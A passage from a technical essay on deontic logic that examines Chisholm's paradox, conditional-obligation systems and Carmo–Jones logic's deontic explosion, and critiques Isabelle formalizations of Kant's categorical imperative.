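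The four statements are also independent, because a small change can make any one of them false and leave the others true. Moving world 3 to the top of the ranking removes Jones's duty to go. Swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes O(t|g) false, and swapping worlds 3 and 4 makes O(¬t|¬g) false. If Jones is in world 1, the statement that he doesn't go is false. A finer ranking can also express more duties without a new operator. To add that Jones should apologize if he tells his neighbors he's coming and doesn't go, we split world 4 in two and rank the version with an apology higher.

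The contradiction disappears because a duty that holds in general may not hold under an added condition. Jones ought to tell his neighbours, since he does so in the best world, but it does not follow that he ought to tell them if he stays at home. For Doe, the best worlds are those where he doesn't kill his mother, followed by those where he kills her gently and then those where he kills her violently. So he ought not to kill her (O¬k), and if he does, he ought to do it gently (O(m|k)), which does not imply that he ought to kill her (Ok).

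System E has the axiom O(A|A), which implies O(k|k), "given that Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her". This means only that the best worlds where he kills her are worlds where he kills her, since O(A|B) compares only worlds where B is true. The English sentence sounds monstrous because "ought" often suggests something more than this comparison.

A consistency check in system E can be too easy to pass. The system puts no conditions on the ranking, so there may be no best world where B holds, and O(A|B) is then vacuously true for every A. In the extreme case, the ranking doesn't count any world as at least as good as any other, or even as itself, and every conditional obligation is true. A theory containing only conditional obligations and consistent facts therefore always has a model, even if it includes both O(A|B) and O(¬A|B).

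This affects how much we can learn from the later version of the data-protection experiment. In their 2019 paper, Benzmüller and colleagues named a customer, Peter, and replaced the boss with a woman, Mary. SDL again led to a contradiction. When they rewrote the norms as conditional obligations in system E, Nitpick found a model, but it would have found one for any such norms. They also report that Nitpick found a countermodel to the duty to kill Mary. This result is more informative, because that duty can be false only if there is a best world.

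Parent and Benzmüller describe a stronger system, F, which sets a stricter test by requiring a best world for every condition that holds somewhere. In F, O(A|B) and O(¬A|B) cannot both be true if B is possible. The four-world model of Chisholm's sentences meets F's requirement. Replacing g with l and t with ¬e makes it a model of the data-protection norms, so those norms also pass the stricter test.

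### From the conditional duty to the duty itself

If Jones doesn't go, he ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. He doesn't go, so most people would conclude that he ought not to tell them. Inferring OA from O(A|B) and B in this way is called factual detachment, and it is invalid in system E. In the four-world model, O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g are true at world 3, but O¬t is false because Jones tells his neighbours in the best world.

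System E does allow deontic detachment, the step from O(A|B) and OB to OA. For example, if Jones ought to go, and ought to tell them if he goes, then he ought to tell them. A logic that allowed both kinds of detachment without restriction would prove both Ot and O¬t in his case, which D makes inconsistent, so the paradox would return. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* describes how logicians have tended to divide over which kind to keep.

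The loss matters in the data-protection case. The company processes the data lawfully in all the best worlds, and it keeps the data in the best lawful worlds. System E therefore proves O¬e, that the company ought not to erase the data, although it has in fact processed them unlawfully. The theory still contains the right instruction, O(e|¬l), but a program has to include the condition ¬l in its query to retrieve it. Benzmüller and colleagues report no query about erasing for system E, so this problem doesn't appear in their results.

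Doe's case shows why one might still want to restrict factual detachment. Suppose he is going to kill his mother next week but could easily decide not to. Unrestricted factual detachment implies that he already has a duty to kill her gently, simply because he is going to kill her. It seems better to say that he must not kill her at all. But conditional duties would be of little use if we could never conclude from them what somebody ought to do.

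A common compromise is to allow the step only when the condition is settled. This is valid in system E, where □B and O(A|B) imply OA. But □B means that B holds at every world in the model. If it is settled that Jones doesn't go, the model contains no world where he goes, so O¬g is true. Treating his not going as settled lets us infer that he ought not to tell his neighbours, but it also gives him a duty to stay at home, so the model no longer represents him as having done anything wrong.

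Carmo–Jones logic avoids this by distinguishing two senses in which something can be fixed. If Jones has firmly decided to stay at home, his not going is fixed given that decision, but it isn't fixed regardless of what he decides, because he could have decided to go. The logic has a kind of obligation for each sense. Actual obligations concern the alternatives still open given what people have decided, and ideal obligations concern all those that were open before they decided.

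Chisholm's duties are O(g|⊤), O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g), as in system E, but ob now specifies what is obligatory in each context. Factual detachment derives an actual obligation of A from O(A|B) when B is fixed and both A and ¬A are still possible. If it is fixed that Jones will not go, but he can still either tell his neighbours or not, he has an actual obligation not to tell them. He also has an ideal obligation to go and tell them. The two obligations do not contradict each other because they use different operators.

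Carmo–Jones logic also handles Doe's case. Once it is fixed that he will kill his mother, he has an actual obligation to do it gently, as long as he could still do it violently. He has no actual obligation to kill her, because nothing unavoidable is an actual obligation. System E cannot give this answer without losing the original duty.

Carmo–Jones logic gives "ought" two meanings, but it isn't obvious which one people should act on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if people should act on their actual obligations, they can escape a duty by firmly deciding to break it. Once Jones has decided to stay at home, he has no actual obligation to go, even though he could still change his mind. One could answer this by counting something as fixed only when nobody can change it any more, but then Jones's decision alone would no longer give him an actual obligation not to tell.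 Logicians later discovered that Carmo–Jones logic also has formal faults.

### The puzzles as a test suite

Chingoma and Meyer, in *Defeasibility applied to Forrester's paradox*, note that researchers commonly use such paradoxes to validate deontic logics. José Carmo and Andrew Jones drew up nine requirements for a solution, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it should not imply dilemmas or make everything obligatory. A program can check many of these requirements directly. For Chisholm's sentences, the main tests are:

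| Requirement | What to enter | Result wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | All four sentences | A model |
| Non-redundancy | Each sentence as a conjecture from the other three | Four countermodels |
| No dilemma | Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell | A countermodel |
| No explosion | An unrelated duty, such as killing the boss | A countermodel |
| No pragmatic oddity | Jones ought to go without telling | A countermodel |
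| Right verdict | Given that he doesn't go, he ought not to tell | A proof |

System E passes all six. If we drop "given that he doesn't go" from the last row and ask only whether Jones ought not to tell, System E fails. Carmo–Jones logic then passes only for actual obligations, and only when his staying at home is fixed. Someone has to decide which question to test before the program can mark the answer right or wrong.

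Some of Carmo and Jones's requirements concern the translation, and a person must judge whether it meets them. For instance, Chisholm's two conditionals should have the same logical form, and the form of one sentence should not depend on which others accompany it. The literal translation into SDL violates the first requirement, but the stronger "if" in the student handout satisfies it.

A solution should also work for cases that involve no actions and no passage of time. In Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot's example, a residential neighbourhood ought to have no dogs, and if it has no dogs, it ought to have no warning signs. If it has dogs, it ought to have warning signs, and it does have dogs. Some logicians had tried to solve Chisholm's puzzle by giving Jones's duties different times, or by separating his acts from their circumstances. Neither approach helps here, because the duties all apply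 at the same time and none of them concerns an act.

The tests are still in use. Parent and Benzmüller cite Chisholm's paradox as one reason for leaving SDL out of their 2024 study. The 2026 guide by Benzmüller and colleagues describes a course that two of them taught at the University of Bamberg between 2022 and 2025. Students in the course first saw all four SDL translations fail, then moved to logics of conditional obligation.

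Running the tests by machine can also reveal practical problems that a proof on paper would not. A master's student, Meder, embedded a logic of action and time in Isabelle and tried similar experiments, but the model finders did not respond. Benzmüller and colleagues explain that this logic requires infinite models, and the finders look only for finite ones.

A good score is weaker evidence for a logic of conditional obligation than it looks, because logicians developed these logics largely to handle broken duties. The data-protection norms come from real legislation but have the same form as Chisholm's sentences, so any logic that handles one set will handle the other if the translations match. Chains of violations are a harder test, for example working out what Jones should do if he tells his neighbours he is coming, stays at home and then fails to apologize.

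## Do the logics designed for broken duties have faults of their own?

The version of Carmo–Jones logic that Isabelle users have adopted implies that once a duty is broken, everything still possible becomes obligatory. The conditions on the logic's function ob cause this fault.

### The conditions on ob

A context is a set X of worlds, and Y ∈ ob(X) means that the proposition Y is obligatory in that context. There are five conditions:

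- **5(a):** ∅ ∉ ob(X). Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- **5(b):** If Y ∩ X = Z ∩ X, then Y ∈ ob(X) exactly when Z ∈ ob(X). Only the part of a proposition that lies inside the context matters. Given that the doctor doesn't stay, "she stays or sings" amounts to "she sings".
- **5(c):** If Y ∈ ob(X) and Z ∈ ob(X), then Y ∩ Z ∈ ob(X). Two duties in one context add up to a duty to fulfil both.
- **5(d):** If Y ⊆ X ⊆ Z and Y ∈ ob(X), then (Z∖X) ∪ Y ∈ ob(Z). If the doctor ought to apologize given that she walks out, then in any wider context it ought to be that she either doesn't walk out or apologizes.
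- **5(e):** If Y ⊆ X, Z ∈ ob(X) and Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Z ∈ ob(Y). A duty survives in every narrower context where it can still be fulfilled.

Carmo and Jones published the first four in 1997 and suggested that one could add the fifth. Kjos-Hanssen (1996), in *Models of the Chisholm set*, a term paper Jones advised at the University of Oslo, had already given a counterexample in which 5(e) conflicts with the others. Carmo and Jones replied in 2002 that 5(c) was too strong, and they weakened it to apply only if Y and Z can both be true in X. They saw that 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) might still cause trouble, but they kept all three in the system they studied in 2013.

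### From one broken duty to any duty at all

Kjos-Hanssen (2017), in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones*, proved a theorem that reveals a serious problem and doesn't use 5(c) in either form. If A is obligatory and B is unrelated to A, meaning that A and B can be true or false in any combination, then B is obligatory given that A is false.

Let W be the set of all worlds, A "the doctor stays" and B "she sings". The proof takes five lines:

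1. A ∈ ob(W). She ought to stay. This is the assumption.
2. A ∈ ob(A ∨ ¬B), by 5(e). She ought to stay given that she stays or doesn't sing, because she can still stay in that context.
3. A ∨ B ∈ ob(W), by 5(d). The worlds outside the context in line 2 are those where she sings and doesn't stay. Adding them to A gives "she stays or sings".
4. A ∨ B ∈ ob(¬A), by 5(e). Given that she doesn't stay, she ought to stay or sing, because she can still sing.
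5. B ∈ ob(¬A), by 5(b). Given that she doesn't stay, she ought to sing.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) also allows the inference from "she ought to stay" to "she ought to stay or sing". The inference does little harm there by itself, since the doctor fulfils the weaker duty whenever she fulfils the stronger one. Here, though, 5(e) keeps the weaker duty in force in a context where she can no longer stay, so she can fulfil it only by singing.

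The theorem holds under weaker assumptions than those in its first version. Line 2 requires that A is possible, which 5(a) and 5(b) guarantee for anything obligatory, and line 4 requires that B is possible when A is false. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) states the result in this form, for any starting context, in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*. So if the doctor could also walk out without singing, the same proof shows that she has a duty not to sing. Because she can't fulfil both duties, the weak form of 5(c) doesn't combine them, and no contradiction arises.

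### One forbidden world

With the original 5(c), a contradiction does arise if a duty can be broken in two different worlds, u and v. By the theorem, once the duty is broken, it ought to be that u is the actual world, and it ought to be that v is. 5(c) then makes it obligatory that both are, which is impossible and so violates 5(a). So no duty can be broken in more than one world. Nor can two duties forbid different worlds, because 5(c) would combine them into one duty that could be broken in both.

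Kjos-Hanssen turned this into a complete classification. If there are finitely many worlds, the strong 1997 system has only three kinds of model:

- Nothing is obligatory in any context.
- In each context, only what is true at all its worlds is obligatory.
- There is one forbidden world. In each context, a proposition is obligatory if it is true at every world other than the forbidden one, and true somewhere in the context.

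Only the third kind contains a duty that anyone could break. With four worlds there are six models in all, although there are 2^256 possible choices for ob alone. The classification is also a theorem in Lean, in the file *Deontic.CJ1997characterization*.

This system can't represent even Chisholm's puzzle. The puzzle requires two possible situations in which Jones breaks a duty to go by staying at home, one where he tells his neighbours that he is coming and one where he doesn't. Yet the system is consistent, and a model finder would report a model at once.

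Weakening 5(c) removes this result, but it returns if a moral theory includes the principle that no proposition is both obligatory and forbidden in the same context, which Kantians expect to hold. If a duty could be broken at two worlds u and v, then in the context where it is broken, both "u is actual" and its negation would be obligatory. The principle excludes this, so again each duty can be broken in at most one world.

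### The 2022 revision

Carmo and Jones answered the 2017 theorem in *Carmo and Jones' logic for contrary-to-duty obligations revised* (2022). They dropped 5(d), kept the weak 5(c), and added two conditions that had followed from the old ones:

- **5(f):** If X ∈ ob(Y) and X ∈ ob(Z), then X ∈ ob(Y ∪ Z). What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that combines them.
- **5(g):** If Y ∈ ob(X), Z ∈ ob(Y) and X ∩ Y ∩ Z ≠ ∅, then Y ∩ Z ∈ ob(X). Duties form chains, as long as people can fulfil the whole chain.

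Without 5(d), condition 5(f) doesn't follow from the other conditions, so 5(f) had to be added separately. A two-world countermodel in *Deontic.Finset* shows that it doesn't follow.

Carmo and Jones conjectured that the revised conditions no longer make everything obligatory after a violation. They offered a four-world model, but Kjos-Hanssen checked it in Lean and found that it fails condition 5(e). According to *Deontic.Basic*, Carmo and Jones's detailed proof overlooked a case where an intersection is empty. *Deontic.Canonical* proves the conjecture with other models, but those models have a single standard of what is best and contain no further duties for people who fall short of it.

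The revised system has a milder fault, which Kjos-Hanssen found by studying the output of a script in the computer algebra system Maple. James is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F, from best to worst. Given that he gets an A or a B, it ought to be an A. Given that he gets a C or a D, it ought to be a C. Then:

1. By 5(b), "A or C" is obligatory in both contexts. In the first it amounts to "A", and in the second to "C".
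2. By 5(f), given that he gets an A, B, C or D, it ought to be an A or a C.
3. By 5(e), given that he gets a B, C or D, it ought to be an A or a C, because a C is still possible.
4. By 5(b), given that he gets a B, C or D, it ought to be a C.

So if James doesn't get the A, he ought to get a C, even when he could get a B. In another version, if he can't marry his favourite, he ought to stay single, even though he also quite likes her sister.

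The two premises do not state that a B is better than a C. Adding a premise that, given a B or a C, it ought to be a B does not block the conclusion, because the system still implies that it ought to be a C and the weak 5(c) allows both duties.

Chisholm's example has the same structure. If Jones goes, he ought to tell his neighbours, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. By 5(b), "he goes if and only if he tells them" is obligatory in both cases, and by 5(f) it is obligatory overall. By 5(e), it remains obligatory given that he doesn't tell them, where it amounts to "he doesn't go". So given that he doesn't tell them, Jones ought not to go. But 5(e) also preserves his original duty to go, as long as he can go without telling them. The revised logic therefore produces a conflict in the puzzle that logicians built such systems to handle.

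A comment in *Deontic.Canonical* ranks the faults of the three systems in the form of a contrary-to-duty obligation: one should avoid the marriage paradox; failing that, deontic explosion; and failing that, the single forbidden world.

### The data-protection norms again

Work in formalized ethics has mostly used the 2013 version. The Isabelle embedding by Benzmüller and colleagues imposes 5(a), 5(b), the weak 5(c), 5(d) and 5(e), which are enough to prove the explosion theorem. Benzmüller and Parent chose this logic for their data-protection norms because it was "known to be robust against contrary-to-duty scenarios". The conclusions below are deduced from the published conditions and were not reported in the 2018 experiment.

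The company ought to process personal data lawfully. The theorem then implies that, given that it has processed data unlawfully, it ought to erase them, it ought not to erase them, and someone ought to kill the boss, provided that each of these is possible in that situation. The experiment tested whether killing the boss was obligatory, but only unconditionally, so it could not detect this result.

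If the user entered only the conditional question, Nitpick could find a countermodel in which nobody ever kills the boss. Killing him would be impossible in that model, so 5(a) would prevent it from being obligatory. The conditional duty to kill him follows once the user also assumes that a world exists in which the company processes data unlawfully and someone kills the boss.

The unconditional answers are no more reliable. Nitpick's countermodel to the duty to keep the data, which looked like a success, is possible only if it contains no world in which the company processes the data lawfully and keeps them. If the company can do both, the weak 5(c) combines its duty to process the data lawfully with its duty to keep lawfully processed data into a duty to do both. The first three lines of the proof show that whatever is weaker than a duty is also a duty, so the company ought to keep the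 data.

In any model that does contain such a world, the company both ought to erase the data and ought not to, so it breaks a duty either way. If someone could kill the boss in both cases, the theorem makes killing him obligatory in both. Condition 5(f), which follows from the other conditions here, then makes killing him obligatory unconditionally. Carmo–Jones logic therefore passed this test only because the file contained no statement about what the company or anyone else was able to do.

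A consistency check will not reveal the problem. A model in which every proposition that is true somewhere in a context is obligatory in that context satisfies conditions 5(a) to 5(g), with the weak form of 5(c). So a list of duties has a model if each duty can be fulfilled separately, however badly the duties conflict.

The explosion also affects the logic's actual obligations, which were supposed to tell people what to do after a violation. Once it is fixed that Jones will not go, 5(e) applies the duties produced by the explosion to the alternatives still open to him, so he has an actual obligation to tell his neighbours and another not to tell them. Once it is fixed that John Doe will kill his mother, he has an actual obligation to do it gently and another to do it violently.

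Singh's formalization of Kant and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's formalization of Gewirth both use Carmo–Jones logic. Their theorems still follow from their axioms, and many concern what people ought to do when no duty has been broken. But the theories are unreliable guides to what someone should do after acting wrongly, and handling such cases was a main reason for choosing this logic. A proof may also rely on the explosion without anyone noticing. Sledgehammer lists the facts used in each proof, so an author can look for theorems that depend on 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e) together and try to prove them again without 5(d).

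### Other objections

The logicians Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) criticized the 2002 version on other grounds, including its condition 5(d). Suppose that if you water the plants, you ought to water them and post a letter. By 5(d), you then have a duty either to do both or not to water the plants, which they think "does not seem a good obligation". This problem seems minor by comparison, because the duty is only the wide-scope reading of the original conditional. The duty becomes dangerous when 5(e) transfers it to other contexts.

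They also showed that Carmo and Jones's proof axioms were too weak to derive everything that the conditions on ob make valid. Their example satisfies all the axioms but violates 5(d), because a duty holds given p and q and given p and not q, but doesn't hold given p alone. This gap doesn't affect the Isabelle embedding, which uses the conditions on ob directly. Carmo and Jones later gave axioms that are complete for finite models.

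Another objection is that the logic treats its two sorts of "ought" differently, since only actual obligations vary between worlds and lapse when they cannot be violated. Gabbay and Schlechta ask whether someone who cannot kill his grandmother therefore no longer has a duty not to kill her.

In a 2000 review quoted by Kjos-Hanssen, the legal theorist Jaap Hage distinguished reasoning about what is ideal from reasoning about what to do in the real world, and held that a single logic can't do both unless it has separate parts for them. Kjos-Hanssen takes Hage to mean that Carmo and Jones had set themselves an impossible task, but the quoted passage credits them with such a combined logic. The later results cast some doubt on that credit, because the explosion damages the part that deals with the real world.

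### Weakening a condition or changing the logic

In the 2017 paper, Kjos-Hanssen traces the conflict to two different ideas of obligation. Both use a function F that picks out the ideal worlds in each context. On the first idea, anything true at all those worlds is obligatory, so the doctor who ought to stay also ought to stay or sing. This makes 5(d) reasonable but not 5(e). On the second, a proposition is obligatory only if it is true at exactly the ideal worlds of the context, so "she stays or sings" is not obligatory. In that case 5(e) is reasonable and 5(d) is not.

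An author who wants the first idea can delete 5(e) from the Isabelle file but must also replace the definition of O(A|B). Benzmüller and colleagues use a short clause, which requires only that A is obligatory in the context B. Carmo and Jones's longer clause requires A to be obligatory in every narrower context where A is still possible. The two clauses are equivalent if 5(e) holds, but not without it. Under the longer clause, the duty to stay holds wherever the doctor can still stay, while the weaker duty to stay or sing may lapse once she walks out. Kjos-Hanssen describes models of this sort that contain both a duty and a different duty for those who break it.

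The second idea means giving up 5(d), and also 5(f) if the theory is to include duties that apply after someone has broken another duty. Without 5(f), the author can no longer reason by cases. For example, a doctor might have a duty to call given that the patient is awake, and the same duty given that he is asleep, but no unconditional duty to call. A post on a University of Hawaii page mentions a master's project by Jake Fennick that implements the 2017 paper in Isabelle, so an author who wants to try these options has existing work to build on.

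The first idea also leads back to ranking worlds. Kjos-Hanssen proposes replacing 5(e) with a rule that if any ideal worlds remain in a narrower context, those are its ideal worlds, and standards drop only when none remain. A ranking can then be derived from F, although Carmo and Jones had argued that a logic of broken duties doesn't need one. Gabbay and Schlechta also repair the logic by ranking the worlds, and they define both kinds of obligation by the best ones available.

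For most moral theories, a ranking seems the better choice. It keeps 5(d) and 5(f), and if the doctor walks out, the best remaining worlds determine what she ought to do. Systems E and F already work this way. This approach loses factual detachment, so a program's queries must include what has already happened.

Less is known about adjusting the conditions one at a time. In *Deontic independence challenge*, Kjos-Hanssen lists all 128 combinations of the seven conditions and their negations. The paper leaves open whether a model exists for each of more than a hundred of them.

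## Is the categorical imperative consistent once it is formalized, and does it still discriminate?

Singh's formalization of Kant uses Carmo–Jones logic, so it has that logic's trouble with broken duties. But most people who consult the categorical imperative want to know what their duties are. Kant's Formula of Universal Law should prohibit borrowing money on a false promise to repay it and permit borrowing on an honest one. A formal version could fail by contradicting itself. It could also be consistent but fail to distinguish the two promises because it prohibits everything or permits everything.

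### One rule for everyone

Moshe Kroy published a formalization of parts of Kant's first two formulas in *Kant-Studien* in 1976. He did not implement it, but Singh later wrote Kroy's version of the first formula in Isabelle to compare it with her own. Under that version, if an act is permissible for someone, it is permissible for everyone. Olson calls what Kroy formalized a "more trivial Golden Rule".

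The principle captures one of Kant's concerns, that people shouldn't make exceptions for themselves. But a theory that lets everybody lie and a theory that lets nobody lie both satisfy it.

The principle has an even worse problem if "act" covers every property that HOL can express, because it then permits everyone to do anything. Suppose there are at least two people, Ann and Bob, and consider the act "be Ann, and lie". This is the same as lying for Ann but impossible for Bob. So by Kroy's principle, Ann may lie if and only if the impossible is permissible for Bob. The same goes for anything else Ann might do, since "be Ann, and tell the truth" is just as impossible for Bob. All of Ann's acts therefore have the same status. They can't all be prohibited, because some things are bound to happen whatever she does, and prohibiting those would make something impossible obligatory, which Carmo–Jones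 logic excludes. So Ann may do anything, and the same argument applies to everyone else.

Singh does not report this result, but it fits her finding that Kroy's version does not prohibit false promises or violence. The obvious remedy is to exclude acts whose descriptions mention particular people.

### Maxims with goals

Singh's own version is more ambitious and follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who takes Kant to be asking whether a maxim would still achieve its purpose if everybody adopted it. On a rival reading, a maxim fails only if universal adoption would make the act impossible. This explains why false promises are wrong, since nobody would accept promises any more, but it does not easily explain why killing is wrong, since killing remains possible however many people do it.

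Singh's example is a mother who wants to kill her crying children so she can sleep. If all mothers did this, killing would still be possible, but she couldn't count on being alive to sleep, because her own mother might have killed her as a baby. On Korsgaard's reading, the maxim fails because its purpose would be defeated if everyone adopted it.

A formal version of this test has to represent purposes, so Singh defines a maxim as three things: circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. "When I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money" is an example. The remaining definitions are:

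- **Willing:** a person wills the maxim if she does A at every world where C holds.
- **Effective:** the maxim is effective for her if, at every world, she wills it exactly when G holds.
- **Not universalizable:** the maxim is not universalizable for her if, at every world, it is not effective for her if everyone wills it.
- **Well-formed:** the maxim is well-formed for her if, at every world, C implies neither G nor her doing A.

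Under the axiom, then, any maxim that is well-formed for a person but not universalizable for her is prohibited for her. Singh's numbered definitions don't include "prohibited", so the deductions below use the natural formula for it in Carmo–Jones logic, O(¬A(s)|C), which means that in circumstances C, person s ought not to do act A.

### What Singh's checks found

The countermodel showing that Singh's axiom is stronger than the base logic has one world and one person. The model showing that the finished theory is consistent has one world and two people. Models this small are weak evidence of anything beyond these two results.

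The contradiction that Singh found when the axiom also covered badly formed maxims, such as the one about eating breakfast to eat breakfast, takes a few steps to derive from her definitions. Suppose the maxim is Ann's:

1. Ann wills the maxim, because at every world where she eats breakfast, she eats breakfast.
2. At some world she doesn't eat breakfast. The goal is false there although she wills the maxim, so the maxim is not effective.
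3. A maxim that is not effective counts as not universalizable, whatever other people will. The axiom therefore prohibits it.
4. So given that Ann eats breakfast, she ought not to eat breakfast. Nobody can fulfil such a duty, and Carmo–Jones logic excludes it.

Singh concludes that "do X when doing X" can't guide anyone's action, so the categorical imperative was never meant to apply to it. She adds that the Kantian literature does not discuss this condition. Using the program seems to have produced a small philosophical gain.

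She then ran eight tests for properties that a formalization of Kant should have. The bare logic passed none. Kroy's version passed two, because it is stronger than the bare logic and its obligations apply to all people alike. Singh's version passed all eight. The other six tests require that obligations never contradict one another, that two duties amount to one duty to do both things, that acts that not everyone could perform are prohibited, that the theory represents maxims and not only acts, that it can prohibit conventional acts such as false promises, and that it can prohibit natural acts such as killing.

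Singh used the tests while writing the theory, much as programmers do, so she was aiming for a perfect score. Three of the tests check whether the theory prohibits something it should, and a theory that prohibited everything would pass all three. None of the tests checks whether the theory permits anything.

### A test that every well-formed maxim fails

As the first section pointed out, nobody can will a maxim that is well-formed for her. At every world, "C implies A" and "C implies G" must both be false, so the circumstances hold, she doesn't do the act, and the goal fails. The axiom turns this vacuity into a prohibition. Suppose that some maxim is well-formed for Ann:

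1. She does not will it, so it is never the case that everyone wills it.
2. The maxim is therefore not universalizable, because the definition only says what happens *if* everyone wills it.
3. By the axiom, the maxim is prohibited for Ann.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the maxim is about. They apply to lying, telling the truth and rescuing a drowning child.

Singh does not report this result, which is deduced from the printed definitions, but her printed proofs fit it. Her proof that lying is prohibited includes among its assumptions a definition of lying, on which the liar's goal requires somebody to believe a falsehood, and a "convention of trust", under which nobody will believe a certain falsehood if everyone utters it. Kant's argument needs both, but the Isabelle proof cites neither. It uses the form of the maxim, the assumptions that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances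 hold, and the axiom. Every line of the proof would still work if "lie" were replaced with "tell the truth".

The axiom prohibits little, because hardly any maxims are well-formed. The false-promise maxim is not well-formed for Ann if at even one world she has enough money or makes the promise. The axiom covers only acts that she doesn't perform at any world, and nobody can violate a prohibition on such an act.

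Because a shallow embedding doesn't distinguish propositions that have the same truth value at every world, all these prohibitions reduce to a single formula, O(⊤|⊤), meaning that whatever is necessarily true ought to be true. Standard deontic logic (SDL) proves the corresponding formula without the Kantian axiom. Carmo–Jones logic does not prove it, and the axiom adds only this formula to that logic.

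Nitpick's output matches this. For the countermodel showing that the axiom is stronger than the base logic, Nitpick prints the maxim responsible. The maxim's circumstances hold at the model's only world, where the person doesn't do the act and the goal is false. The later consistency check was also easy to pass, because the model had to satisfy only one trivial obligation.

Singh reports, as one of the eight test results, that her version of the axiom stops obligations from contradicting one another. This result is harder to reconcile with the printed definitions. The axiom holds in the models of Carmo–Jones logic where everything possible is obligatory, because O(⊤|⊤) is true in them. But if such a model has two worlds, Ann can have both a duty to stay and a duty to leave, so the axiom as printed allows contradictory obligations. Perhaps the test applies only to well-formed maxims, for which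 it is trivial, or the Isabelle file differs from the definitions in the paper.

### Jokes and murderers

Singh showcases two proofs of permissibility in her Harvard thesis, presenting them as solutions to two central controversies about Kant. The first concerns jokes. Critics object that if Kant prohibits lying, he must also prohibit telling a tall story for fun. Korsgaard answers that a joke, unlike a lie, can work without anyone believing it. Singh defines a joke as a maxim whose act is knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal does not require anyone to believe it. Isabelle verifies her proof that any well-formed maxim of this kind is permissible.

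But the axiom prohibits every well-formed maxim. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", then no maxim can satisfy the lemma's assumptions, and the lemma holds vacuously. The problem probably comes from the goal, which is false at every world in a well-formed maxim. A false statement implies anything, including that somebody believes it, so the goal of a well-formed maxim always "requires" belief, while the goal of a joke never does. The Isabelle proof cites exactly the facts that conflict (the maxim's form, that it is well-formed, and that it is a joke) and does not use the categorical imperative.

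The second proof concerns a murderer who comes to your door and asks where his victim is. Many people think you should lie, but Kant disagreed. Korsgaard points out that the murderer must hide his intentions, so you would be lying to a liar. He wouldn't realize that you knew his intentions, so your lie would work even if everybody lied in such cases. Singh writes these points as assumptions, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But here too the lemma assumes that your maxim is well-formed, so the axiom prohibits it, and the assumptions can't all be true.

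According to a comment beside this proof, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and therefore go unused. That would be a good reason to expect that no prohibition follows, but it wouldn't prove that the lie is permissible. Singh's axiom specifies when a maxim is prohibited but doesn't make the remaining maxims permissible, and the base logic doesn't rule out that everything possible is obligatory. These principles alone therefore can't prove that an act is permissible if someone could refrain from it. A model in which the lie is not prohibited would have been better evidence than the lemma.

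None of this counts against Korsgaard's arguments, which may well be right. The formal proofs simply don't use them.

### What a repair would take

As a small first correction, the definition of "well-formed" could require that Ann fail to act at *some* world where the circumstances hold, rather than at every world, and that the goal fail at some world where they hold. Her breakfast maxim would still fail this condition, and the false promise would meet it.

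The definition of willing would also have to change. As printed, Ann wills a maxim only if she acts on it at every world where the circumstances hold. If a well-formed maxim requires a world where they hold and she doesn't act, she still can't will one. The test would remain vacuous, and it would now apply to ordinary acts, so both telling the truth and not telling it would be prohibited. The definition has to let Ann will a maxim at one world and not at another. Singh's Isabelle proof about lying evaluates willing at a particular world, so her code may already do this.

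The formula O(¬A(s)|C) leaves out the maxim's goal, so it prohibits too much. Suppose Ann's maxim is "When a friend asks me a question, I will tell the truth, to square the circle". The goal is impossible however many people act on the maxim, so the maxim is not universalizable, and prohibiting it seems fair. But under the formula, Ann ought not to tell the truth when a friend asks her a question, whatever her purpose. The same argument applies to a maxim of not telling the truth in order to square the circle, so she also ought not to do anything other than tell the truth.

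This theory would pass a consistency check because it holds in the models where everything possible is obligatory. Nitpick could therefore find a model for a version of Kant's ethics in which nothing Ann can do is right.

Excluding impossible goals isn't enough. Ann could tell the truth in order that not everyone who is asked tells the truth. She can achieve this goal, but not if everyone acts on her maxim, so truth-telling is prohibited again. The prohibition has to apply to doing the act *for that goal*. The theory also needs a clause defining when a maxim is permissible. A good test would be to use Nitpick to search for a model in which people make both honest and false promises to get money, and only the false ones are prohibited.

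### Two maxims that always pass

Diekmann (2023), in *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie*, gives a very different version of the categorical imperative. The German-language document is mainly an introduction to Isabelle, and he warns that his reading of Kant is personal. Diekmann judges acts by their observable results, an approach he expects Kant would have rejected.

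In his theory, an action is a pair of worlds, one before and one after. An intention specifies what change each person is to make in a given world, and it can fail, as when a thief finds nobody to rob. A maxim classifies an action as approved or disapproved from one person's point of view. An intention is moral under a maxim if, no matter who carries it out, the resulting action is approved from everyone's point of view. The categorical imperative requires that if a person's carrying out an intention is approved from her own point of view under a maxim, then the intention is moral under that maxim.

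Diekmann also closes the loophole in Kroy's principle by borrowing John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. An intention is well-formed only if swapping two people, along with everything about their situations, makes no difference to it. The intention "If I am Alice, do this, otherwise do that" fails this condition.

Diekmann's file contains only definitions and no new axioms, so it can't introduce a contradiction. The question is whether the test distinguishes good maxims from bad ones. It can be proved in Isabelle that a maxim which approves of everything passes, and so does one which approves of nothing. Diekmann says he has no non-trivial example of a maxim that passes for all intentions.

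If no two people are in the same situation, only the two trivial maxims pass. Suppose everyone owns a different number of coins, Alice owns 2, and Bob is the richest with 4. Take any maxim that approves, from Alice's point of view, of her giving Bob a coin, and consider the intention "if you own 2 coins, give one to the richest person; otherwise, burn all the money". This intention is well-formed because it mentions no names. The maxim approves of Alice carrying it out, since she would only give Bob a coin. By the categorical imperative, the maxim must then approve of anyone carrying it out, including Bob, who would burn the money. The same argument works if we replace the burning with any other change, and the gift with any other change the maxim approves of.

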